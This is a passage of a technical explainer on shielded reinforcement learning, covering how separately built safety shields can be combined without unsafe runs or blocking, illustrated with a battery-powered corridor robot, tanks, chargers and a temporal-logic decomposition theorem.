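# When combining separately built safety shields preserves a global safety guarantee

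## What a shield guarantees and what it means to combine several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it settles on a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that gives a high total reward. In some settings errors are unacceptable. A drone should not have to hit buildings to learn to avoid them, and a penalty for crashing discourages crashes without ruling them out. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nothing guarantees such an agent will avoid unsafe choices, either while it explores or after it has finished learning.

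A shield is a separate filter, computed in advance from a model of the system, that allows the agent only those actions after which it can still stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. The guarantee depends on the shield and the model, so almost any learning algorithm can be used. Building one shield for a whole system often takes too much computation, so engineers build several smaller ones and combine them. The combination does not always keep the guarantees of the individual shields.

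### The model and the safety property

The model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a list of which states can follow when the agent takes a given action in a given state. An action may have several possible successors, which represents uncertainty in the environment. Reinforcement learning usually attaches a probability to each successor, which makes the model a Markov decision process. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) drops the probabilities and keeps only which successors are possible, so a very unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one. The analysis then treats the environment as an opponent in a game who chooses among the possible successors. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone commanded to go north in a southwest wind can move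 north or northeast, and the opponent picks whichever is worse.

A run is a sequence of states and actions that the transition system permits. In the simplest case, a safety property is a set of states that the system must never leave, and a run is safe if it stays inside that set. Some safety properties depend on past events. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. This rule becomes a set of states once the model also records how long ago the valve last moved. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight can prove that it has failed.

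Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with chargers in cells 0 and 4. In each step the robot moves one cell left or right, or stays. A full battery holds 4 units. Each step uses 1 unit, even if the robot stays, but any step that ends in a charger leaves the battery full. The safety property is that the battery is never at 0 outside a charger. If we write a state as (cell, battery), the unsafe states are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The robot may use its last unit to enter a charger, because the battery refills on arrival.

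### The winning region

A shield has to do more than block actions that lead directly to unsafe states. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The winning region is the set of states from which some way of acting keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does. A doomed state is one that is not yet unsafe but lies outside the winning region.

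The standard computation works backwards from the unsafe states, which it marks first. It then marks every state in which each available action has at least one possible successor that is already marked, since from there the environment can force the system into an unsafe state. It repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark, and the unmarked states are the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the size of the graph.

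In the corridor, the first pass marks only (2, 1). From there, moving left leads to (1, 0), moving right leads to (3, 0), and staying leads to (2, 0), all of which are unsafe. The pass does not mark (1, 1) or (3, 1), because a robot in either state can step into a charger. The second pass marks no more states, since a robot at (2, 2) can go to (1, 1) and a robot at (1, 2) can go to cell 0. So of the fifteen states outside the chargers, three are unsafe, one is doomed and eleven are winning.

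The result has a simple form. Outside the chargers, a state with the robot in cell x is winning exactly when

battery ≥ min(x, 4 − x),

where the right-hand side is the distance d to the nearest charger. Suppose the battery b is at least d, and let the robot walk straight to that charger. After k steps, with k smaller than d, the battery reads b − k, which is at least d − k and therefore above 0. At step d the robot is in the charger with 4 units, and it can stay there forever. Now suppose b is smaller than d. After b steps the battery reads 0, and the robot has covered at most b cells, which is too few to reach a charger. No sequence of moves avoids this. The cost of standing still matters here: if staying were free, a robot at (2, 1) could stop for good and its battery would read 1 forever.

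Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, treat the general problem, with any capacity, any set of reload states and any consumption per action. For each state they compute the smallest starting load from which some strategy never exhausts the resource. For the five cells of the corridor these loads are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. They forbid only levels below 0, whereas the corridor also forbids 0, but this makes no difference outside a charger because every further step uses a unit. One number per cell is enough because a path that is safe with some load is safe with any larger one (*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, 2021).

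### The shield

Formally, a shield assigns to each state a non-empty set of allowed actions, such that every run that starts in the winning region and uses only allowed actions is safe. A property usually has many shields, some of them impractical, such as one that sends the robot to the nearest charger and keeps it there. The most permissive shield allows, in each winning state, every action whose possible successors all lie in the winning region. Brorholt and colleagues recall that it is unique and equal to the union of all shields for the property. The union is safe because any action that a shield allows in a winning state can lead only to winning states, so a run that follows the union never leaves the winning region.

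For the corridor battery, the most permissive shield allows the following actions outside the chargers:

| Battery | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| 2 | left, stay | left, right | stay, right |
| 1 | left | none (doomed) | right |
| 0 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

At (2, 2) the robot may go left or right but may not stay, because staying leads to (2, 1). At (1, 2) it may go left or stay but may not go right, which also leads to (2, 1). Either forbidden action would still leave the battery at 1, so a filter that checked only whether the next state is unsafe would allow both. Inside a charger, the shield allows the robot to stay or move inwards.

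The guarantee then needs only a check at each step, because the run starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and the region contains no unsafe state. Much of this depends on the requirement being absolute, meaning that the system must never reach an unsafe state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the requirement is instead a cap on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, no shield can be safe in every case and also leave every safe policy unchanged. In the paper's counterexample, the cap is 0.5 and the system can arrive in either of two states, each with a risky action. A policy that takes the risky action in only one of them is safe, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to reach an unsafe state. A shield observes only the state the system reached, so it must either block a safe policy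 or allow the unsafe one.

An absolute guarantee holds only relative to the model, and it can make a shield too restrictive to be useful. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a move may use a unit of battery without moving the robot. If the model omits this, the table above is wrong, because a robot at (1, 1) that follows the shield can slip and run out of battery. If the model includes slips without limiting their number, every state outside the chargers is doomed. The shield is then correct but useless in practice, since the robot can only stay in its charger. Könighofer and colleagues accept that the worst-case view may be overly conservative and recommend it for applications where a violation is intolerable. The corridor model also assumes that the robot can read its position and battery exactly. With poorer sensors, the shield has to work on beliefs about the state. *Compositional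 shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines winning regions over such beliefs.

### Masking and correction

A shield can constrain a learned policy in two ways. Under masking (also called pre-shielding or preemptive shielding), the shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from before each decision. Under correction (post-shielding), the policy chooses freely, and the shield replaces any choice that is not on the list. At (1, 2), a masked policy can choose only left or stay. A policy under correction may choose right, and the shield then substitutes left or stay using a rule the designer fixed beforehand. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the policy submit a ranking of actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

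Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, offer both masking and correction in one software library. Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, while correction works with any algorithm but needs a fallback function, which can be as simple as "brake". Correction also makes the learning signal less clear, because the agent proposes one action and the environment rewards another. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the system executed. Alshiekh and colleagues add that under correction the shield must stay on after training, since the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

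With a single shield, masking actions and correcting them are equally safe, since the executed action is on the shield's list of allowed actions either way. The choice matters when there are several shields. Their masks can be intersected to leave only the actions that every shield allows, but a correction yields a single action, so whichever shield corrects last can override the others.

### Why one shield is often too expensive

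*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) estimates that the time to compute a shield grows in proportion to the number of states. The corridor has 5 cells and 5 battery levels, so one robot has 25 states. Two robots with a battery each have 625, three have 15,625, and ten have about 95 trillion, with 59,049 joint actions in each state. Every added variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take, so Brorholt and colleagues describe the computation as exponential in the number of state variables.

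Memory in the safety property multiplies the number of states again. The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues has a capacity of 100 litres and one valve, yet the game that combines its water levels with the three-second rule has 602 states. Even a single battery can be a problem, as Blahoudek and colleagues note, because a model that includes the charge level in its state grows in proportion to the capacity, which is exponential in the number of digits needed to write the capacity. Their algorithm avoids this growth by storing thresholds, but that depends on the special structure of resources.

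Könighofer and colleagues recommend reducing the number of states by dropping every feature that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address in the drone example. They report that current methods can handle billions of states, but ten corridor robots have many thousands of times that number.

### Four ways to combine shields

The alternative is to build component shields, each for one property, one agent or one region of the system, and combine them into a controller called the composed shield. Published methods combine component shields in four ways.

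When several properties constrain the same actions, the composed shield can be the intersection of the component shields, which allows only the actions that every component allows. For example, a corridor robot with a battery shield and a keep-out shield for part of the corridor could take only the actions that both shields allow. Brorholt and colleagues define this intersection for two strategies over the same states and call the strategies compatible if they share at least one action in every state.

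When several agents act at once, each can have a shield that restricts its own actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each agent its own non-empty mask of allowed actions. Because the agents choose separately, any combination of one action from each mask can occur, so the set of possible joint actions is the product of the masks. Such a set is called rectangular, or Cartesian, and many sets of safe joint actions are not rectangular.

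Correcting shields can also be connected in series. The first shield receives the policy's action and outputs either that action or a replacement, each later shield does the same with the previous shield's output, and the last output goes to the motors. Without an added check, the final action does not go back through the earlier shields.

Each component shield can instead guard a region of the state space, with control passing from one shield to another as the system moves. Brorholt and colleagues describe such factored shields for systems with many agents, where an agent joins or leaves a shield at border states. They add that the method saves little unless very few agents ever interact.

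### Unsafe runs and blocking

A composed shield can fail by allowing an unsafe run. Suppose two robots with sufficiently charged batteries are in cells 1 and 3 of the corridor and must never share a cell. Either robot can safely enter cell 2 if the other does not. If each robot's shield allows every action that belongs to some safe joint choice, both shields allow a step into cell 2. Neither shield can ensure that the other robot stays out, so both robots can enter and collide.

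It can also fail by blocking, which means reaching a state where the composed shield allows no action. This can happen even between two shields for the same property. At (2, 2), a battery shield that always heads for cell 0 allows only left, and one that always heads for cell 4 allows only right. Both meet the definition of a shield, but they have no allowed action in common. Two most permissive shields for the same property cannot conflict this way, because they are identical. Most permissive shields for different properties can. At (3, 1) the battery shield allows only right, so combining it with any shield that forbids right there leaves the robot no allowed action.

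Component shields are conflict-free if their allowed sets share an action in every state the composition can reach. Staying inside all the winning regions at once does not guarantee this. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) proves that every state in the intersection of several winning regions has a successor in the intersection, assuming mutual safety closure. Roughly, this assumption means that whenever a path so far leaves each safety objective achievable separately, it leaves all of them achievable together. Without it, every successor of a state in the intersection can lie outside at least one region, and that region may differ from successor to successor.

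Blocking is easy to overlook because a composed shield that blocks every action can still satisfy the safety guarantee, which requires only that no allowed run is unsafe. If the shield allows no action in the initial state, no run goes beyond that state, so the guarantee holds as long as the state itself is safe. Formal definitions therefore add a second requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues count a shield as correct only if it always offers at least one action. Brorholt and colleagues define strategies as non-empty, so their theorems about combined shields apply only when the combination exists.

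The physical system keeps running when the list of allowed actions is empty. If a robot at (3, 1) has no allowed action and its software does nothing, it stays where it is, and one step later its battery reads 0. Real controllers need some rule for this case. Pranger and Könighofer's library, for instance, falls back on the least unsafe actions whenever no action meets the required threshold. Under an absolute guarantee, the composed shield did not allow any of these fallback actions, so the statement about allowed runs no longer covers what the robot does next.

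## Three conditions that together make combination safe

Combining component shields causes neither unsafe runs nor blocking when the components are sufficiently separate, as defined by three conditions. Under these conditions, the combined shield is also as permissive as a single shield for the whole system.

Suppose a system has n components. Its state is a list s = (s₁, …, sₙ) with one entry per component, and a joint action is a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ). In each step the environment also picks an input e from a fixed set. The input represents everything uncertain, such as the weather or power demand, and may affect several components at once.

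The components have disjoint controlled variables if no actuator belongs to more than one of them and the system can carry out any combination of their actions. They have non-interfering dynamics if the next state of component i is a function fᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ, e) of sᵢ, aᵢ and e alone. They have independent specifications if s is safe exactly when every sᵢ is safe for its own component.

Let Wᵢ be the winning region of component i, computed from that component's model alone, and let Mᵢ be its most permissive shield. Let W and M be the winning region and the most permissive shield of the whole system. If all three conditions hold, then

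W = W₁ × … × Wₙ, and M(s) = M₁(s₁) × … × Mₙ(sₙ) for every s in W.

The system is in a winning state exactly when every component is, and the global shield allows a joint action exactly when each component's shield allows its part of that action.

Ten battery robots, each in its own corridor, show how this works. Each robot has 25 states, of which 21 are winning (eleven outside the chargers and all ten inside them). By the theorem, the ten robots together have 21¹⁰ winning states, about 17 trillion. One table with 25 entries serves all ten robots, so nobody has to list these joint states. If the first robot is at (1, 2) and the second is at (3, 2), the first robot's shield allows left and stay, and the second's allows stay and right. The four resulting combinations are the only safe ones for these two robots.

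### The proof

Suppose every component i is in its own winning region Wᵢ. Each Mᵢ(sᵢ) then contains at least one action. Because the controlled variables are disjoint, choosing one allowed action per component gives a joint action that the system can carry out, so the composed shield does not block. When the environment picks e, component i moves to fᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ, e), because the dynamics do not interfere. This is one of the successors in the component's own model, and Mᵢ allows aᵢ only if all of those successors lie in Wᵢ. The new state is therefore also in the product of the winning regions, and the same argument applies at every later step. No Wᵢ contains an unsafe state, so by independence of the specifications every state along the way is safe. Hence every state in the product is winning.

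For the converse, suppose some component i is outside Wᵢ. In the game for that component alone, the environment has a reply to every action, and these replies drive the component into an unsafe state after finitely many steps. In the whole system, the environment can give the same replies and ignore the other components. Nothing the others do changes how component i evolves, and once component i is unsafe, so is the whole state. Unlike the shield of component i, a global controller sees every component and can remember the past, but the environment's replies work against any sequence of actions aᵢ, however the controller chooses it. So no state outside the product is winning, and the two regions are equal.

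It remains to show that the product of the shields is the most permissive shield. M allows a joint action at s when every possible successor lies in W. Since W is a product, this means that for every input e and every component i, the state fᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ, e) lies in Wᵢ. Equivalently, for every component i, every input e keeps it in Wᵢ, which is the definition of aᵢ belonging to Mᵢ(sᵢ). Giving controllers memory does not permit more actions, by an argument in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026). If a winning strategy permits an action after some history, the rest of that strategy wins from each possible successor, so the most permissive shield permits the action too.

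The exchange of the two clauses is also why shared inputs do no harm. Suppose that in cold weather a step uses 2 units of every robot's battery instead of 1. Either all robots use 1 or all use 2, but the separate shields also guard against impossible cases in which one robot is cold and another warm. These extra cases do not make the shields more restrictive, because robot 1 has to survive the cold whether or not robot 2 is cold at the same time. The correlation would matter if the requirement compared the robots, as a minimum distance between two drones does. Drones in the same wind drift together and keep their distance, but shields that treat each drift separately would block safe moves. A minimum distance is not a conjunction of one requirement per drone, so the theorem does not apply to it.

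### What safety alone requires

The safety half of the proof holds under weaker conditions. Each component's model must include every move the component can make, but it may include others. The component requirements must imply the global one, but not necessarily the reverse. The composed shield is then still safe, but it may be too restrictive, in extreme cases leaving no winning state.

Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017) proved a theorem along these lines in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*. They divide a system's control inputs among several subsystems and compute each one's maximal safety controller, their name for a most permissive shield. The global safe set must be a product of ranges, one per state variable. The subsystems may affect each other's dynamics, because each one assumes that a variable it does not model could take any value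 in its safe range. The composed controller is then safe. If it allows an action in the starting state, it never blocks, because the subsystems set different inputs, so their choices cannot conflict.

The composed controller is also maximal if no two subsystems model the same state variable, but only among controllers for the composed model, which already treats the influence of neighbours as uncertainty. If the models overlap, the composed controller may have no starting state even though every subsystem has some. A global state has to agree with all the subsystems on the variables they share, and there may be no such state.

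Brorholt and colleagues prove a similar one-directional result for teams of agents. They compute each agent's shield on a projection of the system that keeps only the variables the agent observes and treats everything the other agents might do as a move of the environment. If the combination of these shields exists, it is safe. They add that the theorem is often of little practical use, because an agent facing such an unrestricted environment may have no shield.

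### One control for two requirements

Each condition is needed in the sense that, without it, the other two do not guarantee a sound combination. Suppose a forklift must move exactly one crate per step between two stores that hold x and y crates. Its control u is either +1, which moves a crate from the second store to the first, or −1, which moves one back:

x′ = x + u, y′ = y − u, with u ∈ {−1, +1}.

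The requirement is the conjunction of x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 at all times. The two stocks share the control u, but once u is fixed, neither affects how the other changes.

For the first store alone, every x ≥ 0 is winning, because u = +1 always keeps the stock from falling. Its most permissive shield allows both moves when x ≥ 1 and only +1 when x = 0. By symmetry, the second store's shield allows both moves when y ≥ 1 and only −1 when y = 0. At (0, 0) both stores are in their winning regions, but the allowed sets {+1} and {−1} share no action, so the composed shield blocks.

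No way of combining the shields can keep the whole system safe starting from (0, 0), because either move makes one stock negative. Yet the product of the component regions includes that state. If each store had its own control, with x′ = x + u₁ and y′ = y − u₂, the shields could choose u₁ = +1 and u₂ = −1 in the same step, and (0, 0) would be winning, as the theorem requires.

### One component changes another

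Two tanks each hold at most 5 units and must not overflow. Tank 1 receives 1 unit per step from outside and releases 0, 1 or 2 units per step through its outlet into tank 2. Tank 2 drains 1 unit per step when its outlet is open and nothing when it is closed. Each tank has its own actuator, and the safety requirement is a conjunction of one condition per tank, but the discharge from tank 1 changes the level of tank 2.

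Suppose the designer of tank 2's shield expects an inflow of at most 1. On that assumption every level from 0 to 5 is winning. The shield keeps the outlet open at level 5 and leaves the choice free below. Tank 1's shield checks only that tank 1 does not overflow, so it allows a discharge of 2 whenever the tank holds enough. Let both tanks start at level 4, with tank 1 discharging 2 units per step and tank 2's outlet open:

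| Step | Tank 1 | Tank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 (overflow) |

Both shields allowed everything that happened. Tank 2's shield is correct for its model, but the model leaves out the moves that caused the overflow.

Rebuilding tank 2's shield for an inflow of up to 2 fails, because the level can then rise by 1 in every step even with the outlet open. From level ℓ the environment can force an overflow in 6 − ℓ steps, so no level is winning and tank 2 has no shield. When the two tanks are controlled together, all 36 combinations of levels are winning, because neither level changes if tank 1 discharges 1 unit per step and tank 2's outlet stays open. Tank 2's original shield would be correct if tank 1's shield also kept its discharge to at most 1 unit per step.

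Meyer and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated building with four rooms in a ring. Each room has a heater and a permitted temperature range. A room's next temperature is a weighted sum in which each neighbour's current temperature has weight 0.45. Room 2 has to stay between 19 and 22 °C, while one neighbour may be anywhere from 17 to 22 °C and the other from 20 to 23 °C. The neighbours alone can therefore shift room 2's next temperature by 0.45 × (5 + 3) = 3.6 degrees. This is more than the 3-degree width of room 2's permitted range, so a controller that reads only room 2's temperature has no safe heater setting.

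To compute controllers, they divided each room's range into equal intervals, so that one interval from each room makes up a cell of the joint state space. They counted the cells from which the controllers could keep all four rooms in range, for three designs:

| Intervals per room | Cells in total | One controller for the building | One per room, reading the neighbours too | One per room, reading only its own |
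|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 525 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,900 | 8,710 | 0 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 145,180 | 143,480 | 0 |

The calculation for room 2 explains the last column, since finer intervals do not narrow the neighbours' ranges. Letting each controller read the neighbouring temperatures recovers nearly all the states once the intervals are fine enough. The controllers still set only their own heaters, so the isolated controllers lost every state because they lacked information about their neighbours.

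Sometimes no sensor supplies that information. Brorholt and colleagues simulate a platoon of cars in which each car controls its own acceleration and must keep a safe distance from the car in front. A car with another behind it has no shield for this on its own, because the follower can run into it, leaving both stuck at a standstill and unable to avoid the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues note that letting the car observe its distance to the follower does not help.

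### A requirement that does not split

Suppose two car chargers share a 10 kW supply. Each charger sets its own draw, either 0 or 7 kW, and has no effect on the other, so control and dynamics are both separate. The total must stay within 10 kW. If each shield checks only its own charger's draw, it allows 7 kW because that is under the limit. Both chargers can then draw 7 kW at once, for a total of 14 kW, which exceeds the limit.

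The cap can't be split into separate requirements for each charger. Suppose it could, so that the cap held exactly when both chargers met their own requirements. Since (7, 0) and (0, 7) are both safe, 7 kW would meet each charger's requirement. Then (7, 7) would also be safe, but it isn't. In general, a requirement splits into one requirement per component exactly when exchanging entries between two safe states never produces an unsafe one.

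Brorholt and colleagues use an example of the same form, with two variables that are each 0 or 1 and only (1, 1) unsafe. If the local requirement for each variable keeps every value that occurs in at least one safe state, it keeps both 0 and 1, so the local shields allow everything and the system can reach (1, 1). Brorholt and colleagues therefore keep a value only if every global state containing it is safe, which leaves just 0. Under this rule, neither charger could ever draw power. A designer could instead reserve the supply for charger 1 and require charger 2 to draw nothing. These per-charger requirements imply the cap, so the combination is safe, but charger 2 stays idle even when charger 1 is off.

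The same limit appears in supervisory control theory, an older branch of control theory in which a supervisor keeps a system within its requirements by disabling some of the events that could occur next. Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen (2016), in *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control*, note that building a supervisor for each subsystem independently works only when the specification is local, meaning that it can be split into a separate requirement for each subsystem.

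### The theorem in temporal logic

Engineers also split up requirements other than safety. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite runs, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Reactive synthesis automatically derives a program from such a statement. The program reads input variables, which the environment sets, and writes output variables. A specification is realizable if some program satisfies it whatever the inputs are. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing (2021), in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*, prove conditions under which two smaller specifications can replace a large one.

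Their definitions treat a specification as its language, the set of all infinite sequences that satisfy it, where each step of a sequence records which variables are true. Let the specification s range over the variables V, and let the subspecifications s₁ and s₂ range over V₁ and V₂. To compose the two languages, take every pair of sequences, one from each, that agree on the variables they share, and merge them. The languages of s₁ and s₂ are independent sublanguages of the language of s if this composition gives exactly the language of s. Their Theorem 3.1 then has three hypotheses:

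- V₁ and V₂ together contain all of V.
- V₁ and V₂ have only input variables in common.
- The languages of s₁ and s₂ are independent sublanguages of the language of s.

If these hold, s is realizable if and only if both s₁ and s₂ are.

Requiring V₁ and V₂ to cover V ensures that each output has at least one subtask responsible for it. This condition is mild, since a program can set an output that no requirement mentions to any value.

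The rule that only inputs may be shared corresponds to the condition that controlled variables be disjoint. For a single output o, a program can satisfy "o is always true" or "o is always false", but not both. The languages of these two requirements still compose correctly, since the composition and the language of the conjunction are both empty. The theorem does not apply because they share an output. Shared inputs cause no such conflict, since neither program sets them.

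Finkbeiner and colleagues' counterpart to independent specifications is independent sublanguages. Their example, with input i, is "o₁ is eventually true, and whenever i is true, o₂ is true at some later point or at once". This splits into two halves, one for each output. If "and" becomes "or", it can't be split this way. Any behaviour of i and o₁ alone is then compatible with the specification, because o₂ might satisfy the other half, and the same holds for i and o₂. The two projections therefore accept every sequence, and so does their composition, including sequences in which both halves fail. The charger cap has the same structure, since it amounts to "at every moment, charger 1 is off or charger 2 is off". Finkbeiner and colleagues show that the two sides of an "and" always have independent sublanguages, so for conjunctions only shared outputs can stop the theorem from applying.

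The proof is similar to that of the product theorem. Suppose programs f₁ and f₂ realize s₁ and s₂ and run side by side, each reading its own variables and writing its own outputs. The restriction of any resulting sequence to V₁ is one that f₁ can produce, so it satisfies s₁. Likewise, the restriction to V₂ satisfies s₂. The two restrictions agree on the shared variables because they come from the same sequence, so their merger is in the composed language, which is the language of s.

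Now suppose s₁ is unrealizable. Then the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of choosing inputs such that every response violates s₁. The environment can use this counterstrategy against s by ignoring outputs outside V₁ and setting inputs outside V₁ arbitrarily. Every resulting sequence violates s₁ when restricted to V₁. Any sequence that satisfies s also satisfies s₁ when restricted to V₁, so the resulting sequences all violate s, and s is unrealizable too.

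None of the hypotheses involves dynamics, because a specification of this kind has no separate model of the physical system. The dynamics have to go into the formula instead. For the two tanks, the requirement on tank 2 would be "if the level changes according to the inflow and the drain, it never exceeds 5". The inflow is an output of tank 1's controller, and the requirement on tank 1 also involves that output. Interference therefore appears as a shared output, and the theorem does not allow the split.

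Theorem 3.1 covers requirements that shields for safety properties cannot express, such as "o is eventually true". However, it yields only one working program, whereas the product theorem yields every safe action. No most permissive controller exists for "o is eventually true", because a controller that allowed every finite delay before setting o would also allow waiting forever. Finkbeiner and colleagues also give algorithms that find suitable splits.

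### Sufficient but not necessary

Shields may still combine safely when a system breaks one of the conditions, as in the forklift example. Every move leaves the total x + y unchanged, so the system can be at (0, 0) only if it starts there. From any other start with no negative stock, the total is at least 1, so the stores are never both empty. When one store is empty, the other store's shield allows both moves, including the one that the empty store needs. The composed shield therefore never blocks, and it allows exactly the moves that a global shield would, even though the two shields share their only control.

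Interference can also be harmless, or nearly so. Suppose tank 1's outlet can pass at most 1 unit per step. Its discharge still changes the level of tank 2, but tank 2's original shield now covers every possible inflow. All 36 combinations of levels are winning, which matches the product of the component regions. The product of the shields is slightly too strict, because at level 5 tank 2's shield requires an open outlet even though closing it would be safe whenever tank 1 discharges nothing.

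In some industrial systems, the components' specifications are not independent. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) studies infrastructure such as road tunnels, where a typical rule lets an actuator act only while certain other components are in given states. For example, a barrier might be allowed to close only while a traffic light shows red. The components share no events, however, and earlier work by Goorden and colleagues gave easily checked properties under which the rules as written already form a supervisor that is safe, maximally permissive and nonblocking, meaning that the system can always still reach a designated goal state. Goorden and colleagues call those properties rather conservative, since some systems violate them and still need no further computation. They relax the properties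 by drawing a graph of which components' rules depend on which others, and show that it is enough for this graph to have no cycles.

*Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) proves that even when components share events, separately computed supervisors match the global one, provided they can observe all the shared events. With complete observation, a similar result holds when supervisors can disable every shared event. In the paper's case study, nine local supervisors together produce the same behaviour as a single supervisor for the whole system. For continuous systems, *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) finds that results computed part by part can be exact or only conservative, depending on which controls and disturbances the parts share.

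A specification without independent parts may still divide into modes of operation. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis Using Mode Decomposition* (2023) splits a safety specification this way and composes the resulting controllers in sequence instead of running them at the same time.

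## Shields that restrict the same actions

A single agent often has to meet several requirements, each with its own shield, and these shields restrict the same actions. The product theorem does not apply because the shields share their controlled variables. For the forklift between two stores, for instance, the composed shield blocked in a state that lay in both winning regions. Intersecting the allowed actions always rules out unsafe runs, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action.

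Suppose n safety properties apply to one transition system. Property i has the winning region Wᵢ and some shield Sᵢ, which need not be the most permissive one. In state s, the composed shield allows the actions in S₁(s) ∩ … ∩ Sₙ(s). Let W be the joint winning region, the set of states from which a single strategy can maintain all n properties forever.

### The intersection never allows an unsafe run

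Any run that starts in W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ and uses only actions that the composed shield allows is safe for all n properties. For each property i, the run starts in Wᵢ and Sᵢ allows every action in it, so the run is safe for property i by the definition of a shield.

The proof uses one shield at a time, and adding another shield can only remove runs. It therefore holds for any number of shields, however permissive, and for any behavior of the environment. It doesn't require independent specifications or non-interfering dynamics, because each shield enforces its property against everything the whole system can do. A shield may use a smaller model as long as that model includes every possible move. For example, a shield that keeps the corridor robot out of one cell can ignore the battery, so it needs a model with 5 states instead of 25.

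This leaves blocking as the only possible failure. If the shields are conflict-free from a given starting state, the composed shield always allows at least one action and all its runs are safe. Following it is a strategy that maintains every property, so the starting state lies in W. If the shields are conflict-free from every state in W, their intersection is a shield for the conjunction of the properties.

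Most permissive shields are conflict-free from every state in W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ exactly when this intersection equals W. That conflict-freedom implies equality follows from the previous paragraph. For the converse, suppose the sets are equal and take any state in W. Some action there has all its successors in W, and therefore in every Wᵢ, so every shield allows it. When the sets are equal, the composed shield is also the most permissive shield for the conjunction, because "all successors lie in W" and "all successors lie in every Wᵢ" are then the same condition.

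In general W is smaller than W₁ ∩ W₂, because a state belongs to the intersection even if the strategy that maintains property 1 differs from the one that maintains property 2. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring compatible strategies to have a common action in every state of the system. This is stricter than necessary, since it also rejects shields that lack a common action only in states no run can reach.

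### A corridor with a forbidden cell

Suppose the charger in cell 0 of the battery corridor is closed for repairs, and a second shield keeps the robot out of that cell. The property this shield enforces depends only on the robot's position. All states in cells 1 to 4 are winning for this property, because the robot can always stay where it is. The most permissive shield for it forbids left in cell 1 and allows everything else.

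Let the robot start in cell 2 with a full battery, and let its policy choose left, then stay, then stay again. The two most permissive shields allow the following actions along the way:

| State (cell, battery) | Battery shield | Keep-out shield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | left, stay, right | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| (1, 3) | left, stay, right | stay, right | stay, right |
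| (1, 2) | left, stay | stay, right | stay |
| (1, 1) | left | stay, right | none |

Both shields allowed every step, and the robot is now stuck. Moving left would take it into the closed cell, and staying or moving right would leave it with an empty battery outside a charger. If the shields corrected the action one after the other instead, the last one would determine which property the robot violates. A safe joint strategy did exist at the start, because the robot could have gone right twice, reached the charger in cell 4 with two units of battery left, and stayed there.

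The robot can also get stuck without wasting time. From the charger in cell 4 with a full battery, three moves to the left lead to (1, 1), and both shields allow all three.

Each shield is correct for its own property, which has a winning strategy from (1, 2), but the two strategies are incompatible. The battery shield's strategy relies on the charger in cell 0, one step away, while the keep-out shield's relies on the robot being able to stand still forever.

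### A common action now is no promise for the next step

At (1, 2) the intersection contains only one action, and that action leads to the state where the robot blocks. The decisive mistake came earlier, at (1, 3), where the robot stayed when moving right would have avoided blocking. A filter that only checks whether the intersection is nonempty in the current state would have detected the problem two steps too late.

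A filter that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can still miss the conflict if the corridor is long enough. In a corridor with cells 0 to 100, chargers at both ends, a battery that holds 100 units and cell 0 again closed, a robot at (1, 99) has just enough charge to reach the other end. If it stays for one step, it no longer does. The two shields still have an action in common for the next 97 steps, because the battery shield treats the closed charger at cell 0 as reachable.

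*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as non-blocking if it allows at least one choice in the initial state and every choice it allows leads only to states where it again allows a choice. The paper's models have uncertain transition probabilities, and the condition must hold for every transition the model admits. In the corridor, the plain intersection violates this condition at (1, 2).

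### Deleting states until no conflict remains

The repair is a backward computation like the one that produces a winning region. It starts with the intersection of the winning regions,

X₀ = W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ,

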